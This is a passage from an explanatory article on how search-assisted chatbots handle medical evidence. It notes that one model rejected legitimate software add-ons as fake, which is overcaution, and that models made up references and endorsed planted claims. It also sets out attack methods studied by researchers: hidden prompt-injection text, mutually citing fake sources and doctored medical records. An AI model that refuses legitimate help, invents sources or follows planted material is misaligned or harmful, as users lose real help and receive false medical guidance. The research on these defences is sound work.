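| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three, which are products for researchers, did not handle any paper correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools rely on databases that their makers don't regularly update from sources such as PubMed. They tested OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health care. It did well on the overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers.

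The tests covered only 15 papers, so the differences among the general chatbots mean little. The scoring was strict, and an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. But a tool could score well in the third column by failing to find the paper at all. The tests ran from June to September 2025, and the companies have since replaced many of these versions.

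Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers into a question, such as which study concludes that a certain stem-cell product may help treat a brain tumour. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and identified the retraction in 46 of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and identified the retraction in 32. More than a third of ChatGPT's answers from retracted papers, and more than half of Grok's, therefore gave no warning.

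DeepSeek relied on a retracted paper only once, mostly because it made up references in 82 of its 93 answers. These figures don't show how often retracted papers turn up in ordinary use, because every question targeted a retracted paper. None of the three models called any of 20 sound papers retracted.

Models can't reliably identify retracted papers from their training alone. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models offline, using the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. All the papers had been retracted well before the models' training data ended. The models described between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted, and all three were wrong about the same 125 papers. When a model did identify a retraction, its explanation was often wrong.

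Thelwall's comparison set also accidentally included three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. Given the full text, the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a model can use a retraction notice if it appears in the input. Software that splits a paper into passages may drop the title that contains the notice.

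Software can check for retracted papers more dependably than the model can. Most papers have a permanent identifier, which the software can look up in the retraction records of PubMed or Crossref (the organisation that registers many of these identifiers) before a passage from the paper goes into the model's input. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend this kind of check. They say research tools should exclude or clearly label retracted papers, and general chatbots should label them, since someone may have a good reason to ask about one.

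Labeling a retracted paper is also fairer than removing it when the finding still holds after correction. One of the 15 papers was a 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it because of errors in how some participants were assigned to diets, then republished it with a corrected analysis and broadly similar results. Neither step covers a review or guideline that relied on a retracted trial but has no notice of its own.

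### Restricting the search to guideline sites

An allowlist limits a model's search to approved websites. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, tested one in neurology with 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology (AAN) guidelines, half factual and half describing a patient. Three Perplexity models answered each question four times with the open web and four times with the search restricted to aan.com and neurology.org, which hosts the academy's journals.

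Two neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the percentage of answers rated correct.

| Model | Open web | Two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4 | 78.1 |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8 | 87.7 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2 | 89.0 |

Sonar, the most basic model, gained the most and gave about a third fewer wrong answers under the restriction. The share of wrong answers hardly changed for the two stronger models, so their gains came from inaccurate answers becoming correct.

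When Sonar searched the open web, answers that cited a news site, blog or general health site had half the odds of a higher rating. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro showed no clear link between its sources and its ratings, and stronger models may be better at ignoring poor pages. But these are correlations, and a hard question could lead to both poor sources and a poor answer. Comparing answers from open and restricted searches gives better evidence, because the questions stayed the same.

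The main weakness of the experiment is that the questions and the approved sites came from the same organisation, so the restriction sent each model to where the answer was. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that authoritative sources in general, rather than these two sites, explain most of the gain. They point to OpenEvidence, which searches a broad collection of biomedical literature and got 82.5% of the same questions right.

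Those results are also roughly what one would expect if much of the benefit came from searching the exact source of the questions. OpenEvidence did only slightly better than the two stronger Perplexity models did on the open web, and the restricted versions of those models scored five to seven points higher still. But the products use different models, and OpenEvidence returned identical answers each time, so the comparison can't settle whether this explanation is right. As a better test, Masanneck and colleagues propose asking questions from the American guidelines while restricting the search to European ones.

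### Who chooses the list

An allowlist is easy for a hospital or developer to adopt, since it needs no retraining and may be a single setting. A list of health agencies, hospitals and journals would have kept nearly all the stem-cell clinics out of the answers in Snyder's study. People can also inspect and debate the list, which is much harder to do with a ranking model's weights.

The benefits of limiting a model to a list of approved sources will vary by subject. Masanneck and colleagues note that neurology has well-defined, high-quality guidelines. For a rare disease with no guideline, the best source might be a case report in a journal that isn't on a narrow list, and the model would find only a loosely related page or nothing. Such a list also covers publishers rather than individual papers, so it can let in retracted work. Labenbacher's test included retracted papers from *The Lancet*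 and *Science*, which almost any list of medical and scientific journals would include.

The company that sells the product often draws up the list of sources, and so decides which medical guidance counts. A list drawn up in the United States could give a Norwegian patient the wrong screening age or recommend a drug that Norwegian pharmacies don't stock. Google's summaries already show a similar bias, without a published list. For health queries in English, Zha and Chang found that 48.2% of the sources were local in Australia and 33.7% in the United States, compared with 8.5% in Norway, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. They identified local sources by national web endings such as ".no", so they missed local organisations that use ".com" or ".org".

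When Zha and Chang asked the same questions in Korean instead of English, the share of local sources in South Korea rose from 2.7% to 36.4%. In Japan, asking in Japanese raised it from 16.6% to 57.5%. A fixed list of approved sites would need a version for each country, and perhaps a rule for people who live in one country and search in another's language. Masanneck and colleagues suggest having software choose the approved sites for each question, based on the medical field and the user's role. This would make the list more flexible, but if the software chose the wrong sites, later steps could not find the right source.

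Official sources can also disagree or change. Reputable bodies have recommended different ages for starting breast screening, so an allowlist with only one of them makes a disputed judgement look like settled fact. Until November 2025, the CDC's web page on autism and vaccines stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC then rewrote the page to call that claim not evidence-based, although large studies had found no link. An allowlist approves web addresses, so a system that trusted the CDC's site would have accepted the new text too. If the CDC had been its only source on vaccines, the system would have had no contrary evidence to retrieve.

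Including several independent bodies makes a search more likely to find such a disagreement, though the model must still weigh the sources correctly. The people who maintain a list can also keep dated copies of important pages and review changes before the system uses them. This review would delay urgent warnings, such as one about a contaminated drug, as well as bad edits.

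## False material published to be found

Anyone can publish a web page, and some people do so in the hope that AI systems will find it and repeat its claims. The simplest method is to present false evidence openly, such as a made-up study in which a supplement lowers blood sugar, which could also fool a human reader. A page can also contain text that human readers don't see but that tells the model what to say, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. This can work because the model receives retrieved pages in the same input as the developer's instructions, and only training teaches it not to follow instructions in the pages. Someone can also add false entries to a private document collection, such as a hospital's archive of past cases. This requires access to the collection, but the false entries then don't have to compete with the rest of the web to be retrieved.

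Ordinary sales pages can mislead a chatbot too, but their authors aim them at customers.

### An invented eye condition

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, which they described as soreness and darkening around the eyes caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*.

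The preprints contained many signs that they were bogus. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that his university and its city do not exist. The methods section stated that the paper and its 50 patients were made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

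By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Some of the questions named it, while others were only about darkened eyelids and blue light.

A question that names the disease presupposes that it exists. The team had invented the name, so a search for it could find little except their own pages. There was also no counter-evidence to find, since doctors don't write pages to refute diseases that nobody has heard of. The only clues that the disease was fake were the warnings in the preprints and the fact that no textbook or health agency mentioned it. A model that read only a snippet might have missed the warnings.

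When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms without naming the condition, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. The published accounts don't include the number of questions the team asked, so there is no error rate to compare with other tests.

The disease also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. In their discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and said that research on the mechanism was under way. The journal, *Cureus*, withdrew the article in March 2026. Its notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), lists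 three irrelevant references as grounds, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagreed with the decision.

For 16 months, a search limited to peer-reviewed journals could have found a study of real patients that treated bixonimania as a genuine disease. A check for retractions would not have flagged the study, and it had none of the jokes that showed the preprints were fake. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the study made chatbots more likely to accept the disease, but the published accounts include no test of this.

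### Training, live search or both

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how web material enters a model through training. She points to Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data, but also mentions that chatbots take in live information.

The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from live search. Developers collect most training data months before they release a model, and chatbots were describing bixonimania within weeks of the first blog post, so models in use that April are unlikely to have learned the word in training. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, also lists Perplexity, a search engine, among the systems that accepted the disease.

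Later models could have learned about bixonimania from training or from search, because their training data may include the blog posts, the preprints and the journal article. To tell which, an experimenter could ask the same version of a model about the disease with search turned off and then on. The experimenter should also ask about a second invented disease that nobody has written about. A model that describes that disease too is making up an answer to fit the question.

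An error is easier to correct when a model finds it through live search than when the model learned it in training. The preprint server has taken both papers down, which helps with live search once search engines drop their copies. But a claim learned in training stays in the model's parameters until the developer retrains or replaces the model, although a search may turn up a correction in the meantime.

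Tangermann reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later said that the disease was real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. The change could have come from different search results, a different version of the model or random variation in its answers. *Nature* published its report in April 2026, and a search for the name now brings up news stories about the hoax, so a chatbot that correctly identifies bixonimania as fake today might still describe a newly invented disease as real.

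### Planted pages in a controlled test

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often models endorse planted claims. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and invented a product, service or similar target for each question. One health question was about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and the planted material promoted a made-up supplement as clinically proven to manage blood sugar.

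Each of 13 models answered every question once with real Google results and six times with different kinds of planted material among the results. This gave 308 cases per model, 264 with planted material. This material replaced either the first result or the first three in a list of up to ten. Models could search again, and searches that moved away from the original topic returned only real results. Another model judged whether each answer recommended the target, counting recommendations even if they came with advice to consult a doctor.

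No model recommended an invented target when the search results contained no planted material. The table shows the percentage of cases with planted material in which each model recommended one.

| Model | All subjects | Health only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 3.0 |
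| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4 | 7.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1 | 12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 19.7 |

The average for health was 6.9%, about half the 13.4% for all subjects. Models may have learned more about diabetes than about legal services in training, or the real pages in the health results may have been better. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The health figures are also less certain, because each rests on 66 cases built from only 11 questions. Even if all 66 cases were independent, a model that failed in none of them could still have a true failure rate of about 4%.

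These rates also assume that the search finds the planted page. Chen and colleagues sent each model's first search to results that already contained it. In real use, the chance of a bad recommendation is roughly

P(planted page retrieved) × P(recommended | planted page retrieved)

and the experiment measures only the second factor. If false pages reached the results for 5% of similar health questions, Gemini 3 Flash's 19.7% would become about 1%. The first factor probably varies a lot. It should be high for an invented word such as "bixonimania" and much lower for "type 2 diabetes", where the planted page has to outrank hospitals and health agencies.

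Some answers moved towards the planted claim without recommending the product. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it departed from a reference answer in the direction the attacker wanted, then compared the score with that of the same model's answer from clean results. Of the 799 health answers that didn't recommend the product, 56 (7%) scored at least 0.3 higher than the clean-results answer. Five of these came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never recommended a planted target. Some of the 56 may reflect ordinary variation between answers, because for nine of the 13 models, the health answers that didn't recommend the product moved slightly away from the planted claim on average.

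### Why agreement between sources is persuasive

How often models recommended the target depended heavily on the kind of planted material. The next table gives the percentage of cases in which they did so, averaged over all 13 models.

| What the researchers planted | All subjects | Health only |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to the model | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hidden text presented as evidence | 2.4 | 1.4 |
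| A false snippet for a neutral page | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| One page that looked authoritative | 14.2 | 7.0 |
| Three sources that agreed | 24.8 | 8.4 |
| Three sources that cited one another | 37.2 | 23.1 |

Hidden instructions almost never worked. Gemini 3 Flash followed them in 2.3% of cases, but when the same hidden text contained a false research finding instead, it recommended the target in 18.2%. Developers train models to ignore instructions in web pages, but they can't do the same for evidence, because the search is meant to find it. The 2.3% figure applies to one fixed set of instructions, and an attacker who kept revising them might do better.

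In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate rose from 39% with one false source to 55% with two and 77% with three, as long as the sources looked different. Repeating the same authoritative-looking page two or three times made little difference.

Agreement between independent sources is good evidence, so a model is right to give it weight. Suppose the odds that a supplement works are 1 to 20, and a favourable review is three times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. One review raises the odds to 3 to 20, a probability of 13%. Three independent reviews multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 3, raising them to 27 to 20, or 57%. But if one person wrote all three, the second and third add nothing, and the probability should stay at 13%. A model will overestimate the probability if it treats a news story, a forum thread and an institutional report by the same person as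 independent because they look different.

The position of the planted pages had no clear effect. Three agreeing planted pages succeeded 77% of the time at the top or bottom of the list and 64% in the middle. Order mattered much more in Xiao and Yu's experiments, perhaps because their models had to choose documents from short snippets, whereas the search tool here usually supplied the page text with each result.

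### Doctored records in a medical collection

A private medical collection may be small enough for a few false entries to matter. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested systems that search by image. These systems compare a patient's X-ray or tissue slide with those in their collection, retrieve the closest match, and give the model the accompanying report.

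The researchers added doctored entries that made up less than 1% of the collection. They altered the images imperceptibly so the system would retrieve them more often, and paired them with plausible but misleading reports that might, for example, understate how serious a finding was. Cruder errors work less well because models tend to correct them using what they learned in training.

Adding the doctored entries to the clean collection lowered performance by an average of 8.78% across five models. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 61 without retrieval and 73 with a clean collection, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With the doctored entries added, it averaged 65 over two retrievers. On the questions for which the system retrieved a doctored entry, it scored 50. This is lower than its overall score without retrieval, so retrieval seems to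 have done harm on those questions, although they may also have been harder than the rest.

Yang and colleagues tried removing entries with unusual images, unusual text, or reports that didn't match their images. None of these filters greatly changed how often the system retrieved the doctored entries, which resembled genuine ones in all three respects. A hospital would probably do better to control who can add records and keep a history of every change, so that staff can trace a suspicious report to its origin. This wouldn't stop someone with legitimate access from adding false entries, but it would make those entries easier to find and remove.

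### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against planted web pages is to warn the model about them. Chen and colleagues gave three models a prompt that told them to rank sources by reliability, treat web content as potentially hostile, and accept a claim only if two or three independent sources supported it. The attacks' success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. The prompt didn't help Gemini when the attacker planted three sources that cited one another (65.9% without it and 68.2% with it), since these could appear to meet the requirement for two or three sources.

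The software around the model can also make it recommend planted targets more often. With the standard settings of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, DeepSeek and MiniMax recommended fewer planted targets overall, but Gemini's rate for a single authoritative-looking page rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. A developer therefore needs to test a defence on the exact combination of model and software that patients or doctors will use.

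Asking a model to check its own work may not help much either. On the technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own corrupted answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw only the question and the answer, rated them at 0.30 and rated answers that the planted material had not corrupted at 0.75, so a separate checking model might catch many of the bad ones. Nobody has shown that this works for health answers, where a plausible supplement might arouse less suspicion.

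The models that best resisted planted pages seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answers on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched less, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied more on knowledge from training. Relying on training protects against planted pages, but it could lead a model to disregard a new safety warning that contradicts what it learned.

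Suspicion can also lead a model to reject legitimate sources. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations. Even with clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When the researchers planted three agreeing sources for a made-up add-on, Claude always rejected it and GPT-5.4-mini always recommended it.

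Claude's false rejections may be specific to OpenClaw, since Claude made none in small tests with other software, but medicine has a similar problem. A model whose training ended last year can't easily tell a drug approved last month from an invented one, because both have unfamiliar names and only a few recent pages about them. If the model refuses to discuss any such drug, it won't be fooled by planted ones, but it also can't help a patient who has just been prescribed a new drug.

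Chen and colleagues recommend checking where claims come from and whether sources are independent, though they didn't test such checks. One way is to trace each claim to its origin and count all the pages that depend on that origin as one source. Ten newspaper articles about one drug trial, for example, would count as one source. This approach should lose less genuine information than rejecting suspicious pages.

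Software can also check official records, such as a regulator's database for a drug, a registry for a trial or a standard classification for a disease. Bixonimania would not have appeared in the classification. The made-up diabetes supplement is harder to catch, because US regulators don't approve supplements before they go on sale, so a real one may have no approval record either. New diseases can also be missing from official records. Patients were describing long COVID in 2020 before any official classification listed it. A system that can't find a condition should therefore report that it found no official record, rather than tell the patient that the condition doesn't exist.

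## Whether the model reads and weighs what it finds

A search can return the right page and the answer can still be wrong. In Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds, for example, some models opened the counter-evidence and adopted the wrong answer anyway. There are four ways this can happen:

- The model doesn't open the page that contains the answer.
- It opens the page, but the answer doesn't reflect what the page contains.
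- It adopts a false claim from a document, although its trained-in knowledge was right.
- It keeps a wrong or outdated belief from training, although the document is right.

The last two are opposite errors in a knowledge conflict, so a change that reduces one may increase the other.

### Answering from snippets

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) measured how often models skip the page, using 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained. Sixty-two were clauses newly added to revised sections of US drug labels. The others concerned company revenues and executives, athletes' clubs, deaths, and whether a chemical causes cancer. Each fact had an outdated value and a current one, so the researchers could distinguish outdated answers from other errors.

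In one test, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim with a link to PayPal's website, although Chriss's successor had replaced him five months earlier.

With OpenAI's own web search, Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of cases. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and five open-weight models, one of which they tested both with and without reasoning, a fixed list of ten results for each fact. The list always included the page with the current value. With this list, Luna answered from snippets alone in only 9.9% of cases, so the rate depends on the search software as well as the model. The open-weight models ranged from 2.6% (gpt-oss-120b) to 76% (Qwen3-8B). The table pools all the models.

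| What the model did | Stale answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 87 of 1,366 | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 17 of 990 | 1.7% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 8 of 632 | 1.3% |

Some of this gap may come from differences between models, since Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and was also the least accurate on open questions. The worst rates also come largely from sports questions. When the open-weight models answered these from snippets alone, 53 of 262 answers (20.2%) were stale, compared with 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. Without sports questions, the rates in the top and bottom rows would be about 3.1% and 1.2%.

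Sports snippets are unusually misleading. They contained the player's current club for 72% of the facts and the former club for 70%, so a model could easily pick up the wrong one. For drug labels, the snippets contained the new clause for only 5 of 62 facts and never contained the outdated value. A model that answers a question about a label from snippets alone will usually have to guess or rely on what it learned in training. The 6.4% is a poor estimate of the risk in medicine, but there is more reason to open the page in medicine than in sports.

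Models may also make more errors in ordinary conversation than in these tests. Most prompts asked for a verdict in a fixed format, usually with "cannot verify" as an option. In a check without search, adding that format made Luna 17.5 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim.

### Supplying the page directly

Walters and colleagues tested whether models would answer correctly if they did read the page. They asked three models to check claims about 50 footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026. Each claim named the player's former club. The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated claim with no documents, with a list of search results it could open, and with the player's Wikipedia page already in its input. The totals vary because the models sometimes returned no answer.

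| Model | No documents | Search results | Page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma 4 opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search results, and it made no mistakes when it had the page. It failed because it didn't read the pages, which a developer could fix by putting the full text of the top results into the input. Processing the longer input takes more compute, and the full text would help less with a drug label than with a Wikipedia page that names a player's club in its first line.

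Giving Qwen3-8B the page only halved its errors. Qwen also accepted far more outdated claims with search results than with no documents. The search results may have misled it, but every claim in this test was false, so a model that rejected nearly every claim when it had no documents would show the same pattern.

A simpler remedy is to repeat the question after each page, because a model that has read several thousand words may no longer be looking for the right thing. Walters and colleagues tried this on 157 cases where models had failed to find the one outdated line in a short list of facts, and the models then got 41 of them right (26%). They re-ran only the failures, so the test doesn't show whether repeating the question would also turn some right answers wrong.

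### Two answers competing inside the model

A model that has the right page and still gives the old answer may seem to have ignored the page. Walters and colleagues checked this by looking inside three open-weight models. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers that the final layer uses to predict the next token. The logit lens is a method that turns the numbers at an intermediate layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if the model stopped there.

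Each prompt listed some facts about a player, including the former club as if it were current, and asked which club the player belonged to. A second version added the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page. The researchers compared the two versions at the point where the model was about to name the club:

- Δ(new) = new club's score with the page − its score without the page
- Δ(old) = old club's score with the page − its score without the page

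Anthony Gordon had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. Adding the page raised Barcelona's score in a late layer of Qwen3-8B by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96. This shifted the difference between the two scores by 21.55 in Barcelona's favour, and the model answered "Barcelona".

In the 40 cases where Qwen3-8B gave the new club, the page raised the new club's score by an average of 9.46 over the upper third of the layers and lowered the old club's by 7.39. In the 13 cases where it repeated the old club, the page raised the new club's score by 3.42 and lowered the old club's by 2.41, which was the right direction but not far enough. In these failures, the new club typically ranked higher partway through the upper layers, and the old one overtook it near the end. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, but in Gemma 4 the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

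These measurements describe the failure but don't establish its cause, because the researchers did not change the scores inside the model to see whether the answer would change. The prompt also stated the old club, so some of the wrong answers may come from the model following the user's text rather than from its training. All the cases were sports transfers, where the answer is only a word or two long.

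### Health pages that contradict each other

In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with true and false medical pages. They took 81 yes-or-no questions from the TREC health misinformation tracks, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, and built 920 test cases. Each case has one web page that supports the right answer and one that supports the wrong answer. The pages average 2,347 words.

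The models answered with no document, with each page alone, and with both pages in each order. Meditron3-8B and Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B with extra medical training. The figures are the percentage of answers that were correct.

| Model | No document | True page | False page | True, then false | False, then true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
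| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8 | 87.6 | 41.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |

The right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would beat every model in the false-page column. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did worse even with a true page than with no page. Reliance on knowledge from training can't explain this drop, but the models may have had trouble with long, informal web pages.

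The false-page scores partly measure how well the models follow instructions, because the prompts told them to answer from the document, which was false. But developers of search tools often give similar instructions to discourage made-up answers, so the problem isn't limited to the test.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated two failure rates:

- over-reliance on training = P(wrong with the true page | wrong with no document)
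- vulnerability to false pages = P(wrong with the false page | right with no document)

For Meditron3-8B these rates were 38.3% and 31.9%, and for Llama 3.1 they were 66.5% and 58.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to fail by relying too much on training. However, the two rates have different denominators. Meditron3-8B was wrong without a document in only 17.6% of cases, so it stuck to a wrong answer despite a true page in about 7% of all cases (17.6% × 38.3%), while a false page turned its right answer wrong in 23.5%. When a model already knows most of the answers, false pages can mislead it in many more cases than true pages can correct it.

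In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) ran the same test on six open-weight models, some of them newer. Average accuracy was 82.4% with no document, 91.6% with a true page and 42.5% with a false one. With both pages, it was 82.5% when the true page came first and 71.4% when the false page came first. Reversing the order changed 18.6% of the answers. In one case, Qwen3-8B's answer to whether exercise can lower cholesterol went from a near-certain yes to a near-certain no when the false page was moved ahead of the true one.

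The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was much less sensitive to order, with a gap of only 2.1 points that could be due to chance. Its accuracy still fell from 87.2% with no document to 36.5% with a false page.

### Trials of ladders and mustard gas

A model might reasonably give some weight to a false page about coffee, because the page is plausible. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested models with evidence that no doctor would believe. They started with MedEvidence, which pairs questions about treatments with the trials that Cochrane reviewers used to answer them (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*).

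Mo and colleagues took 203 of these questions and replaced the name of the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, a treatment for a different condition, an everyday object or a toxic substance, which produced 809 altered questions. They asked nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, whether the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

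The models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones when they answered without the trials. When given the trials, they mostly gave the same answers as they had for the real treatments. For example, Llama 3.1 8B concluded that offering people a ladder after a positive HIV test increased their use of HIV drugs. Mo and colleagues found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 responses. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the responses based on trials showed no sign that anything was wrong. A few responses did point out problems, including one that called cocaine inappropriate in an HIV regimen and questioned the article's reliability.

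Telling the models to be sceptical helped only a little. With that instruction, each model chose "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often, on average, for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Mo and colleagues tried two other remedies on two small models. One used a separate model to flag implausible evidence, and the other showed each small model the answer it had given before it received the trials. Both remedies made the models more likely to detect the problem, but the models still tended to follow the trials.

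In a case study of the word "toaster" in Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers to separate treatments from ordinary objects. After about six mentions in the altered trials, the classifier labeled "toaster" as a treatment. Scattering the word through unrelated trial sentences did not have this effect. The finding covers one word in one small model, but it fits the idea that a model can represent a toaster correctly at first and lose that representation as it processes the text.

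The questions asked what the supplied studies found, and a model that reports this accurately is arguably doing its job, so the experiment doesn't show that these models would tell a patient to take mustard gas. The reports were also genuine apart from the swapped name, so a reader could take the new name for a code name or a typing error. A model also shouldn't reject everything that sounds dangerous, since arsenic is a standard treatment for one type of leukaemia. But an answer that reports a benefit from a poison should at least point out that the evidence is strange, and the models' answers rarely did.

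### When to follow the documents

A model that always follows the documents it retrieves will repeat their false claims, but if it always relies on what it learned in training, it will ignore new evidence. Which policy is better depends on how often each source is wrong.

Suppose a system gets 100 questions. The answers to 80 of them have been settled for years, and the model gets 90% of these right from training alone. The answers to the other 20 have changed recently, and it gets 20% of these right from training alone. The search returns one document per question, and documents are equally likely to be wrong in both groups. The table shows the number of right answers under three policies.

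| Policy | 5% of documents wrong | 15% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | 95 | 85 | 70 |
| Always trust training | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Trust training on settled questions, documents on changed ones | 91 | 89 | 86 |

Following the documents works better than relying on training when fewer than 24% of the documents are wrong. The mixed policy is best once more than 10% are wrong, but it requires the system to know which answers have changed. A model can't learn that from its training alone. Document dates can help, and so can the subject, since drug labels change more often than anatomy.

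The averages from Han and colleagues give a similar result. Models scored 0.916 with one true page, 0.425 with one false page and 0.824 with no document. If *w* is the share of false pages, accuracy with one page is 0.916 × (1 − *w*) + 0.425 × *w*, which falls below 0.824 when *w* is more than about 19%. This threshold applies to questions whose answers were on record by 2022, so the models could have learned them in training. For a drug approved last month, a model would do better with documents than without them, even if many were wrong.

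*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis in which trained-in knowledge and retrieved evidence disagreed in 19.2% of cases. The trained-in knowledge was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the retrieved evidence in 52.6%, so always following either one would have been wrong about half the time.

Their system, CLEAR, decides case by case whether to accept what it finds on the web. The model answers each question three times, once from its training alone, once from a local collection and once from a web search. A checking step then compares the three answers, their evidence and the quality of their sources. If the web answer disagrees with the other two, the system accepts it only if its evidence comes from credible sources, addresses the exact point in dispute and explains why the other answer is less appropriate. A second check looks for the opposite error, trusting the other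 two answers when they agree because both are out of date. If the conflict remains, the system searches again for the disputed point.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the best versions of CLEAR beat the strongest alternative by 11.3 percentage points on one set of medical questions and by 13.7 on another, the largest gains across ten benchmarks. Extra retrieval did not consistently help where the model already did well from training. A developer who had to pick one version in advance could expect smaller gains, because these figures use the best version for each benchmark. All three answers also come from the same model, which may misread the documents in the same way each time.

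A system could also be more selective about when it retrieves. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found that PubMed abstracts helped models check biomedical claims when the abstracts matched the evidence each claim needed, and distracted them otherwise.

### Weighing studies by their design

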